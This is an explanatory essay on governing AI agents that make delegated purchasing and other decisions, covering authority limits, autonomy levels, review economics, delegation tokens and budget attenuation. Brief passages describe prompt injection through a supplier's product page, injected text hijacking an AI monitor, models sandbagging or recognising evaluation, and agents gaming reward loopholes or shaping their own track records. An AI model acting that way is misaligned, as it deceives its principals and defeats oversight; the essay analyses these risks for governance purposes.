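# Governing AI Agents That Make Delegated Decisions: Limits on Autonomy, Monitoring and Decentralised Oversight

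## What it means to hand a decision to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying a supplier. People and firms now use agents for work that involves choices, such as what to buy and from whom, which records to change, and whether to pass part of the job to another agent. Governing such an agent means deciding what it may do, monitoring what it does and keeping a way to stop it.

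Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "AI agent". *The AI Agent Index* (2025) traces the idea of artificial agency back through cybernetics, software engineering and philosophy, but does not settle on a definition. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A language model that can plan and book a holiday for its user has much more of it than an image classifier, which only produces a label.

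The theory of delegating to software is older than language models. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) argued in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* that because an agent does a task on somebody's behalf, any account of its autonomy should rest on the kinds and levels of delegation behind it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, proposed seven practices for keeping agents built on language models safe and accountable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), from Google DeepMind, set out a framework for agents that assign tasks to other agents, monitor them and replace them.

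A principal who delegates a decision to an AI agent hands over judgement as well as labour. Leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which reports the latest measurement from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published on 20 November 2026. But task length is a poor guide to reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives an internal estimate that the company's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks alone in October. Models also did worse in METR's tests where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

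### Capability, authority and autonomy

A firm might use an AI agent to buy its supplies. The agent may spend up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 per week, may buy only from approved suppliers, and may appoint sub-agents to search for prices. The firm is the principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It has made a delegation, which means it has given the agent a task and the authority to make decisions in carrying it out. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, distinguishes this institutional sense of delegation, in which the delegate receives power and responsibility along with the work, from a looser sense in which one party merely relies on something another was going to do anyway.

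An agent's capability is what it is able to do, and its authority is what the principal permits it to do. An agent with a company card that clears payments up to $50,000 is able to place a $30,000 order with a supplier nobody at the firm has heard of, but if its instructions limit orders to $5,000, it has no authority to do so. The scope of that authority is the set of actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that rules, professional norms and personal accountability keep capability and authority separate in human organisations, while only explicit controls do so in software. Without those controls, a system acts to the limit of what it can do. The agent's instructions only state the $5,000 limit, whereas a payment system that declines larger orders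 enforces it.

Autonomy is what the agent may do without asking anyone first. Suppose the firm keeps the $5,000 limit but requires a manager to confirm any order above $2,000. A $3,000 order is then within the agent's authority but outside its autonomy. The firm can raise or lower the $2,000 threshold as it gains experience. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a setting that developers should calibrate to the intended use.

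Even a well-enforced scope can miss what the principal meant. If the workshop needs an $8,000 machine part and the supplier will bill it as two items, the agent can place two $4,000 orders without breaking any limit. Whether the firm would object depends on why it set the limit at $5,000, which the limit itself doesn't show. Bucci and Lu call this gap between the principal's understanding and its technical representation a persistent challenge, since a credential may record which actions the principal allows but not their purposes and conditions.

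When the purchasing agent appoints a sub-agent to compare prices, it passes on part of its task and authority, which is called sub-delegation. Under the rule of attenuation, the sub-agent may receive no more authority than the purchasing agent has. A price search requires much less, because the sub-agent needs access to catalogues but no power to spend. The firm remains the principal of both agents, even though the purchasing agent assigned the search.

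Revocation means withdrawing an agent's authority before it expires, which is different from switching the agent off. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) points out that different parties can hold these two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent that acts for a customer. The customer can revoke the agent's authority to act for it, but the vendor controls whether the agent keeps running. If a firm revokes an agent's authority but forgets to cancel the agent's payment card, the agent can still use the card without permission.

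### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which arises when a party acting for someone else, the principal, has different aims and knows things the principal does not. A human buyer might favour a supplier who sends good Christmas presents, and an employer who never sees the rejected quotes has no easy way to tell. Seeing every quote would help the employer catch this favouritism, but would matter less if the buyer wanted only what the employer wanted.

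An AI agent's aims can differ from its principal's even if the agent is not self-interested. Tomašev and colleagues write that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that training can still cause an agent's behaviour to diverge from its principal's purpose. Designers may give a system an incomplete objective, or the system may exploit a loophole in how they score it. For example, a purchasing agent rewarded for large discounts from list price could learn to prefer suppliers with inflated list prices. The claim about hidden agendas is uncertain, though, because the same paper cites controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognised that they were being evaluated.

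The hidden information is harder to remove because it is often the reason for delegating. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish closed delegation from open delegation. In closed delegation, the delegate carries out a fully specified action, such as ordering forty filters of a given type from a named supplier. In open delegation, it receives a goal, such as keeping the workshop in stock, and works out the means. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that people delegate openly partly because they lack the local and current knowledge to specify the task. A firm without that knowledge also lacks much of what it would need to judge the result.

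They describe another kind of conflict, in which the delegate is trying to help. The agent is asked for forty filters, learns that the price is about to rise, and buys four hundred. It may even be right about the firm's interests. On their account, an agent that can solve problems and choose between alternatives is more likely to produce a result its principal didn't expect, so some of this risk comes with the competence that makes the agent worth using.

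According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the principal can check the outcome itself, assign the check to a third party, leave it to the delegate, or do without one. If a firm's purchasing agent reports on its own purchases, the firm learns only what the agent includes in the report. A bookkeeper who compares orders with deliveries gives the firm independent information, but the work takes time and the firm must pay the bookkeeper's wages.

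### How an agent differs from an employee

Firms already control human buyers with spending limits, approved lists and audits. Most of these controls can also be used on AI agents, but without some of what makes them work on people.

One difference is speed. Four orders at the maximum exhaust the purchasing agent's weekly budget, and software can place all four before a manager has read the first notification. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can handle. For agents, it is the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

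A thousand firms may run purchasing agents on the same underlying model, so a fault in that model can appear in all of them at once, whereas a human buyer's bad habit stays with that buyer. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little diversity among the agents people delegate to makes failures correlated and can set off cascading disruptions. For the same reason, a second copy of a model is a weaker check on the first than a second employee would be.

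An employee can also lose a job or face a lawsuit, but an agent has no wages or property to lose. Shavit and colleagues therefore hold that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. In their hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user notices too late for a refund. Four parties could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others. The developer who trained the model could have made it more reliable, the deployer who built the product around the model could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to delegate purchasing, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

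Bucci and Lu add that human delegates can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it or refuse it, and that automated systems do not replicate this judgement. This is too sweeping for agents built on language models, which developers can train or prompt to ask for clarification, as Shavit and colleagues recommend. But an agent that asks about every instruction saves no time. It is safer for a principal to write out each limit than to count on the agent to notice when one is unclear.

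Finally, agents are susceptible to prompt injection, in which an agent reads planted text and treats it as an instruction. A supplier could hide a sentence on its product page telling purchasing agents that head office has just added the supplier to the approved list. Fraudsters deceive employees too, but a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the supplier's page as text, with no dependable barrier between them. A sentence that works on one copy of a model may well work on the rest. Shavit and colleagues note that the planted text can also hijack an AI system that reads it while monitoring the agent, in which case nobody receives a warning.

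### Which tasks need more control

Purchases need not all be watched equally closely. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, including its cost, its duration and the sensitivity of the information involved. How much control a task needs depends mostly on its criticality, verifiability and reversibility.

Criticality is the importance of a task and the severity of the consequences if it goes wrong. The wrong grade of bolt in a lifting machine could injure someone, while late printer paper is only a nuisance, yet the bolts may well cost less than the paper. A spending limit is therefore a poor measure of criticality when the harm is not financial.

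Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the outcome. Tomašev and colleagues rank mathematical proofs and formally verified code as highly verifiable because a machine can check them. They rank open-ended research low, so it needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive human oversight. They propose splitting a task into smaller pieces until someone can verify the result of each. This works for only part of a purchasing decision. Software can confirm that a price matches the quote and that the supplier is on the list, but the question of whether the supplier will still be dependable next year can't be split into verifiable pieces.

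Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action's effects. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible, but sending the email to an outsider and deleting the database are not. Reversibility can also expire. The airline would have refunded the plane ticket for a time, but the mistaken purchase became a loss because nobody checked it before then. Likewise, an order that the firm can cancel within a day is reversible only if a person or program checks it within that day.

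Controlling an agent takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues allow short, predictable, low-criticality tasks to bypass their framework, because negotiating and verifying would cost more than the task is worth. The purchasing agent could therefore reorder printer paper without those steps, but a non-refundable deposit on custom machinery would justify a manager's attention even at $4,900.

### Controls before, during and after an action

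Testing an agent before deployment catches some faults, but it gives less assurance about long tasks. Shavit and colleagues observe that rare errors compound over a long sequence of actions. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Principals therefore also need runtime controls, which limit or check the agent while it works.

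Some controls act before an action takes effect. A policy engine is software outside the agent that allows, blocks or escalates proposed actions according to written rules. It can reject an order above $5,000, for example, or escalate an order to a manager, who approves or refuses it. Other controls work during the activity. A person or an AI reviewer (a model that judges another agent's actions) can watch the sequence of orders and halt it, and the deployer can make the agent pause at intervals until a human reauthorises it. After an action, a ledger of what the agent did lets the firm find errors, reverse what it can and narrow the agent's scope. Shavit and colleagues argue that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to undo than actions that need approval first.

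The timing of a check also matters, because authority can change. If the system checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts work on Monday, and the firm removes a supplier from its approved list on Tuesday, the agent can keep buying from that supplier. Bucci and Lu recommend checking authority when the action occurs and refusing the action if the system cannot complete the check, for instance during a network failure. They concede that one gap will remain, because a principal may revoke authority just as the agent is using it.

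### When one party holds all the controls

A single company could run a firm's purchasing agent, write its rules, keep its ledger and hold the only means of stopping it. The firm would then depend on that company's honesty and competence for everything it knew about its own purchases. Decentralised oversight divides decision-making, monitoring, record-keeping and the power to stop the agent among more than one party. In an ordinary arrangement, the firm might set the limits, its bank enforce them and an outside auditor hold a copy of the records.

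Some proposals use a blockchain, a record that many computers each keep a copy of and extend by an agreed procedure, so that no single operator can change it unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written and can hold and release funds. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs shared funds or software by votes recorded on a blockchain.

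Tomašev and colleagues propose that principals and agents put their agreements into smart contracts, with formal verification of performance and automatic penalties for a breach. Such a contract could hold the firm's money until a delivery record arrives, so neither side would have to trust the other to pay or refund. But it would enforce only the terms written into it, so a contract with a $5,000 limit per order would still release the money for the machine part if the purchase were split into two $4,000 orders.

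## How much autonomy to grant and when to change it

### Levels of autonomy

Requiring a manager's approval for purchases above $2,000 is one way to set the purchasing agent's autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels, defined by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another agent. To show that a level does not depend on capability, they give one agent, with a fixed model and set of tools, the same request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

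| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user plans and does the research | Direct all the work; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or accepts a suggestion |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does some of the tasks while the user does others | Edit the plan and the work, or take over at any time |
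| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks the user which literature to explore further | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes, though perhaps not take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that needs consent | Choose beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

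The purchasing agent is at level 4, since the manager hears from it only about larger orders. But the level doesn't measure how much the agent could buy, from whom, or how bad a mistake would be. An agent that adds up invoices without supervision is at level 5, yet it can do far less damage than a level 4 agent that pays them. Feng et al. treat the range of an agent's tools as separate from its autonomy.

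Other schemes also account for the stakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level" based on how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent's actions. An agent that commits changes to a code repository can have more freedom than one that sends control commands to a chemical plant, because code changes are reversible. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to describe autonomy. According to Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, the TrustX tool also scores an agent's reach, persistence and access to data before assigning a low, medium or high risk tier.

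Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, argue that discrete autonomy levels are coarse, rest on subjective judgement and cannot track a system over its life. They propose a continuous score instead, and tested it in a simulated "beer game", in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. The score was only weakly related to costs. Greater autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those near the customer. One simulated game is limited evidence, but it does not support the idea that more autonomy means better performance.

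Feng and his co-authors also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. That body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

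The proposed test sets an agent's autonomy level by how much help it needs to complete a set of tasks. The agent first attempts them alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks, at first only giving approvals and then becoming steadily more involved, until the agent succeeds. The rating therefore depends partly on capability, which was meant to be separate from autonomy. An agent that performs badly could fail the first round and be rated level 3, even though it is not designed to consult anyone. The procedure is only a sketch, with no reported trial.

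### When a review is worth its cost

A level describes how a user and an agent share the work, but a firm still has to decide which orders a manager should see. Let p be the probability that the agent's decision is wrong, L the loss if a wrong decision goes through, and c the cost of a review. A firm that wants the lowest average cost should skip the review when

p × L < c.

Suppose the purchasing agent gets 2% of orders wrong and a review takes $8 of a manager's time. If a wrong order costs the firm $300, the expected loss per order without review is 0.02 × $300 = $6, so the review costs $2 more than it can save. If a wrong order costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100 and the firm should pay for the review. The review breaks even when a wrong order costs $8 ÷ 0.02 = $400.

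L is the loss from a mistake, not the price of the order, so a cheap box of the wrong bolts can justify a review when a $3,000 order that can be cancelled does not. A review saves less if the manager misses some errors. If the manager catches 70% of them, the break-even loss rises to about $571.

The rule treats a 2% chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $100. This is reasonable for a firm that makes many independent purchases and can absorb an occasional bad one. It is less reasonable when one fault in a model can cause fifty bad orders in an afternoon. A small firm might then pay for reviews even if they cost more than they save on average. At very high stakes, oversight may cost more than the agent saves, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring can make a human the cheaper delegate for such tasks.

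The error rate is usually the hardest of the three numbers to find. With a $300 loss, the firm should start reviewing once the error rate passes about 2.7%, which is close to the assumed 2%. With a $5,000 loss, it should stop reviewing only if the error rate is below 0.16%. A firm that has used an agent for a week can't tell whether the agent's error rate is above or below either threshold.

### How much evidence a promotion needs

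A common approach is to supervise an agent closely at first and relax supervision as it builds up a track record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this graduated autonomy. It recommends that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, and that deployers match their oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and complexity. A firm might review every order at first, then let the agent place orders below $500 without review, and reinstate review if it makes mistakes.

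Promoting an agent can take hundreds or even thousands of error-free orders. Suppose a firm wants to show that an agent's error rate is below 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the probability of n correct orders in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 error-free orders are therefore enough to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. With one error, the firm needs 473 orders in total. For the $5,000 loss, where the error rate has to be below 0.16%, it needs about 1,870 error-free orders.

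Good agents will also often fail the test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of completing 299 orders without a mistake. If the firm restarts the count after each error and promotes the agent at its first clean run of 299, an agent with a 1% error rate would eventually pass by luck, after about 1,900 orders on average. The firm should therefore count all the errors, including those from before the run began.

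Once the firm stops reviewing orders, it can no longer measure the error rate and learns only of mistakes that cause visible trouble. It can keep checking a random tenth of the orders, though at that rate a new sample of 299 takes nearly 3,000 orders to collect. The firm can reasonably require less proof to demote an agent than to promote one, because demoting a good agent by mistake means paying for some unnecessary $8 reviews, while leaving a bad agent alone may cost much more.

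*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) puts this asymmetry into a formal model. The user fixes a ceiling, B, when granting authority. The agent's active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only when specified evidence supports it. The system grants only the part of any proposed authority that lies within B. A firm could start its purchasing agent with a $1,000 limit and raise it with experience, but only a new decision by the firm could take it above the $5,000 ceiling, however good the agent's record.

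They give two reasons for the ceiling. A record of competent work does not show that an agent will resist prompt injection, and the agent may have produced the test results or logs that make up its record, which would give it partial control over its own authority. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot take its effects beyond the ceiling if certain conditions hold. An external monitor must check every relevant action, correctly bound each action's effects and remain outside the agent's control, and sub-agents must never receive more authority than their parent. The proof does not show that actions below the ceiling are wise or serve the user's purpose.

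### When past cases stop predicting new ones

The figure of 300 cases is valid only if future orders resemble past ones. Three hundred correct orders for printer paper are little evidence that an agent can buy custom machinery, which requires reading technical drawings and judging a supplier's competence. The firm should therefore keep a separate count for each kind of order, which means that the agent may never handle enough rare and expensive purchases to be promoted for them. The same problem limits reputation scores, which also use past work to predict future work.

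The agent may change as well. Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make a grant of authority out of date, including a new model, a new tool, an updated memory and a new sub-agent. A grant can also become out of date when the agent itself stays the same. For example, a coding agent that moves from editing files to releasing them has the same software and permissions, but its next mistake could reach customers. In their model, each grant lists the changes after which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant, even if the agent's next action would be well below the ceiling.

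An agent's authority may also need to change when its surroundings do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A trading agent may have passed a sound evaluation in calm markets, and the results remain valid after a crash, but they no longer apply to current conditions. Shajari's system would then reduce the agent's authority, perhaps to smaller positions or to recommendations only, and restore it when the evidence applied again. The system also numbers each state of authority. If it approves an order under state 41 and the agent's limit shrinks before the order goes out, the system moves to state 42 and rejects the order as stale. Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker. The tests show that the software can follow its rules, but not whether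 it would detect a real crash in time.

All of this depends on someone noticing the change. Saxena reports that companies have been caught unprepared when vendors updated a model or altered a connected service without telling them. Even an announced update creates a problem for graduated authority. A firm that places ten orders a week needs about 30 weeks to collect 299 cases, so if the vendor replaces the model every six months, the firm will never collect enough cases on any one model. It could run old orders through the new model and compare its choices with the known results. This is much quicker, but it can't show how the new model will handle products and suppliers that don't appear in those orders.

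### The Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a theoretical paper from June, tries to derive the right amount of oversight from a single calculation. Its Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle is to spend as little on oversight as will still deliver the required quality. Suppose there are N types of task. Let σᵢ be the share of type i that the agent gets right before anyone corrects it, and let αᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the share of that work which the firm gives to the agent under oversight. Leaving out changes over time, the principle is to

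minimise Σ αᵢ² ÷ √(σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)), subject to Σ αᵢσᵢ ≥ q × N,

where q is the required quality. Because α is squared, doubling it for one type of task quadruples the cost, which discourages concentrating everything in one place. The square root comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. The solution is

αᵢ = (λ ÷ 2) × σᵢ × √(σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)),

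up to a cap that depends on the agent's record. The constant λ is just large enough to meet the quality requirement.

This α, which Azevedo defines as the workload that the firm delegates, is largest for tasks that the agent gets right about 75% of the time. A task with a 99% success rate gets less than a third as much delegation, which seems backwards. The formula would be a sensible way to distribute reviews, because reviewers find few errors in nearly perfect work and have to redo most of the very bad work. The difficulty is that α stands for the burden of oversight in one half of the problem and for delegated work in the other. The formula also has no term for the size of a loss, so it can't replace the expected-loss rule.

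Azevedo's arithmetic about reviewers is more useful than this formula and does not depend on it. If an agent gets 55% of its work right and a reviewer corrects 65% of the errors in the work they see, checking everything makes the final output about 84% correct. To reach 80%, the reviewer must check at least 85% of the output. A firm that needs 90% therefore has to find a better agent or a better reviewer.

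The same arithmetic explains what Azevedo calls masking, where corrections hide an agent's weakness. In the worked example, the agent's recorded success rate is 66.7% and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so the final output is 90% correct. If the agent's success rate falls to 50%, the final output is still 85% correct, so a drop of almost 17 points in the agent's work appears as a drop of 5 points in the results. In the original case, if the firm had looked only at the 90% and dismissed the reviewer, its error rate would have risen from 10% to 33%. Graduated authority is especially prone to this mistake because the agent earns its record while somebody is still correcting its work. Azevedo recommends recording each result before and after correction, and basing authority on the uncorrected one.

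The model assumes that every result is simply right or wrong, that the reviewer always catches the same share of errors, that agents do not adapt to the reviewer, and that separate steps fail independently. The last assumption could easily fail for agents that share an AI model. The model also gives old records less weight, which enlarges the masking effect in the worked example by lowering the agent's success rate from its true value of 80% to 66.7%. Without this reduction, corrected work would overstate the agent's success rate by about 18%, not 35%.

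Azevedo tested the theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, and describes them as internal checks. In one, a policy that relied on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before a person needs to step in, by dividing its spare quality by the rate at which quality declines. A partly reconstructed software workflow with 6.4 percentage points to spare and a decline of 1.2 points per period could run for about 5.3 periods. In simulations the method overestimated this time by about 20%, so a firm that relied on it would step in too late. Azevedo did not test the method in a working business or compare it with strong alternatives. The case for recording uncorrected results is much stronger than that for the optimisation, because it needs only the simple arithmetic of corrections.

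### Autonomy that grows without a decision

The methods above assume that someone decides to give an agent more autonomy. Saxena describes payment agents in banks that gained autonomy without anyone deciding to grant it. At first, the agents flagged anomalies and waited for a person to act. Staff then relaxed the confirmation requirements because the agents were reliable, raised their thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected them to new services. Each change was reasonable, but together they produced high-risk systems that the banks still governed as cautious pilot projects.

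*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) repeats the quotation, names the pattern "authority creep" and lists it among the dominant failure modes in practice. Its only source for the pattern is Saxena, whose account rests on conversations with unnamed banks and payment networks. The account gives no number of cases and appears in an article promoting a classification tool made by Saxena's own institute. It may still be true, but it can't show that authority creep is a dominant failure mode.

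Other evidence is suggestive at best. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, has a category for cases in which authority that users gave for one purpose gradually extended to broader activities. The category is broader than Saxena's pattern, as it includes Microsoft Copilot's continued access to cached material from code repositories that their owners had since made private. That was a failure to withdraw access, not a series of relaxations. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also warns that decisions pass from people to systems by inertia. Its example is the investment firm Two Sigma, which settled charges with the US securities regulator for $90 million in 2025. But a researcher there had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight, so the case shows poor control over a person's changes to software.

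The mechanism is plausible, though nobody has shown how common it is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how people move from approving each action to watching a stream of actions, and then to reading a summary afterwards. People who supervise a system that is usually right stop checking it carefully, and earlier research on automation found this in experts as well as novices. Human approval also holds up software that can finish its work in seconds, and users can remove that delay by turning on automatic approval. The benefit of raising a limit can also come well before the harm. A manager who raises the purchasing agent's threshold saves $8 on the next order, while the loss may not come until the following year.

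Joshi and colleagues suggest storing the threshold as a formal rule in the policy engine, so that raising it would need approval from a higher authority. Their prototype enforces such rules, but how to control changes to them remains an open problem. Saxena proposes reassessing an agent whenever its authority, tools or access to data change materially. That could miss the pattern Saxena describes, because each change in a series of small ones may look immaterial. If the firm raises its threshold from $2,000 to $5,000 in steps of $250, it should compare each new figure with the original $2,000, the last figure anyone properly considered.

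## How authority passes from a person to an agent and its sub-agents

Other companies' systems need a way to check what a firm has allowed its purchasing agent to do. A supplier that receives a $3,000 order can't tell from the order alone whether the agent works for the firm or has permission to spend that much. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, under which a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has permitted the action.

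### Borrowing a login

The simplest way to give an agent access is to share a person's password with it. A manager could log the purchasing agent in to a supplier's website under her own account. The supplier's records would show that she placed every order, and the agent could do anything her account allows, such as changing the delivery address. The $5,000 limit would exist only in the agent's instructions. To withdraw the agent's access, she would have to change her password, which would also lock out anything else that uses it. If the agent needed a sub-agent to use the website, it would have to share the same password, giving the sub-agent full access to her account.

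Letting an agent use a person's login can cause harm even when nobody misuses it. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and gives it a specialist's video assessment, which it can't process because it only reads text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have requested that a human review the video.

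### One grant, step by step

Their design extends two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets one service use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password, as when a calendar application reads a traveller's bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for an identity provider, such as Google or a firm's own login system, to confirm who the person is. The firm could use these standards to authorise its purchasing agent as follows.

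1. The manager logs in to the firm's identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the same provider. The agent's own token contains a unique identifier and can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the other tokens, which ties it to one person and one agent. It lists the approved suppliers, the limits of $5,000 per order and $20,000 per week, an expiry date, and an address where services can check whether she has revoked it.
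4. The agent presents the tokens with its order. The supplier verifies them with the provider and checks that the grant is still in force and covers a $3,000 order.
5. The agent appoints a sub-agent to compare prices and gives it a narrower credential, which covers catalogues only and expires at noon. A supplier can follow the chain from the sub-agent through the purchasing agent to the manager.

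The supplier can enforce the per-order limit but not the weekly one, because it doesn't see what the agent buys elsewhere. The firm's software or its bank has to track the weekly total.

The agent should also sign the request and the permission together. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes a system that signed them separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. A single signature covering both prevented this.

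Someone also has to write the scope in a form that software can check. South and colleagues suggest that the manager describe the limits in ordinary language, and that a language model turn them into structured rules for her to correct and approve. They recommend limiting the resources an agent can reach, such as folders or websites, because these are much easier to list than every task the agent might attempt. The model can still mistranslate her instructions, and she may miss the error in a long set of rules.

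The fifth step is the least developed part of their design. In their example, a project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its permissions in plain language. The accounting agent replies with a structured interpretation, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, which either the user or the project-management agent approves. If the project-management agent approves it, no person has checked the interpretation. The case for the design relies on OAuth's long use rather than on trials with agents.

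### Storing delegations as a graph

A token's contents don't change after it is issued. In *Overlaying Governance*, a June 2026 paper from Huawei, Ibrahim and Li argue that this is a poor fit for agents that keep appointing other agents. Their framework stores delegations in a central graph whose links record who may act for whom. Software checks the current graph before an agent acts.

An agent may open a file only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open that file. The agent must also have an active session, meaning a record that it is currently at work, in the part of the organisation the file belongs to. Suppose Alice delegates to a planning agent for one hour, and the planning agent delegates to a document reader. When the hour ends, both agents lose access because Alice's delegation has expired.

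Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which a firm can combine.

| Type | What it allows | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The agent has all the manager's permissions |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | It may buy only from approved suppliers |
| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | It may buy only from within the firm's network |
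| Depth-bounded | At most K further delegations in a chain | With K = 1, it may appoint a sub-agent, which may appoint nobody |
| Temporal | Action only during a set period | Its authority ends on Friday evening |
| Group | Action only if several people authorise it | Two managers must authorise it to buy machinery |

The depth limit restricts the length of a chain but not the number of sub-agents one agent can appoint. With K = 1, the purchasing agent could still appoint a hundred. The core model covers time limits and other conditions, but the paper only outlines how to add depth limits and group approval.

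Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever an agent receives access, some person has the required permission, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right place. They do not prove that the person delegated that particular permission. If Alice may both read and edit a file, and the firm lets agents inherit both permissions, a document-reading agent with an unconditional delegation from her could also edit the file. To keep the agent read-only, someone has to attach a suitable condition to her delegation.

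The benchmark measured the framework's speed on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The largest Drive case had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. The mean time rose to 2.2 times the baseline because some checks were much slower. The runs with agents also updated the graph, while the baseline runs only read it, so part of the slowdown may come from the updates. These results suggest that a firm could check every action without much delay. The benchmark did not test whether the graph prevents misuse, since it involved no working AI agents and no attacks.

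### Attenuation and the $40,000 gap

The rule of attenuation has a simple formal version. Let S be the set of actions an agent may take, each with its resource, amount and time. When a parent agent appoints a child, the rule requires

S(child) ⊆ S(parent),

so the parent must have permission for every action that the child may take. Tomašev and colleagues want the child to receive only the strict subset it needs for its task, so that an attacker who takes over one sub-agent gains little. They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent can pass on, because an agent that does a job well may be a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it.

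The subset rule works for reading a catalogue, because one agent's reading doesn't use up another's permission. It fails for spending because it checks each sub-agent's limit separately without limiting their total. Suppose the purchasing agent, with its limit of $20,000 per week, appoints one sub-agent to buy tools and another to buy materials, and gives each a weekly limit of $20,000. Both grants satisfy the rule, because the purchasing agent could itself have made any purchase that either sub-agent can make. But together the sub-agents can spend $40,000 a week, or $60,000 with the purchasing agent's own orders. Requiring each sub-agent's limit to be lower than the purchasing agent's hardly helps, since two limits of $19,999 would also pass.

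The purchasing agent therefore has to divide its budget instead of copying it. If B is its budget, b₀ the part it keeps, and b₁ to bₙ the parts it gives to n sub-agents, then

b₀ + b₁ + … + bₙ ≤ B.

A purchasing agent with a $20,000 budget could give $8,000 to a tools agent and $7,000 to a materials agent, and keep $5,000. If every sub-agent that appoints others divides its own budget in the same way, the whole group can spend at most $20,000. A sub-agent that finishes early can return only what it hasn't spent. If the tools agent spent $6,000 and the purchasing agent took back the full $8,000, the group could spend $26,000.

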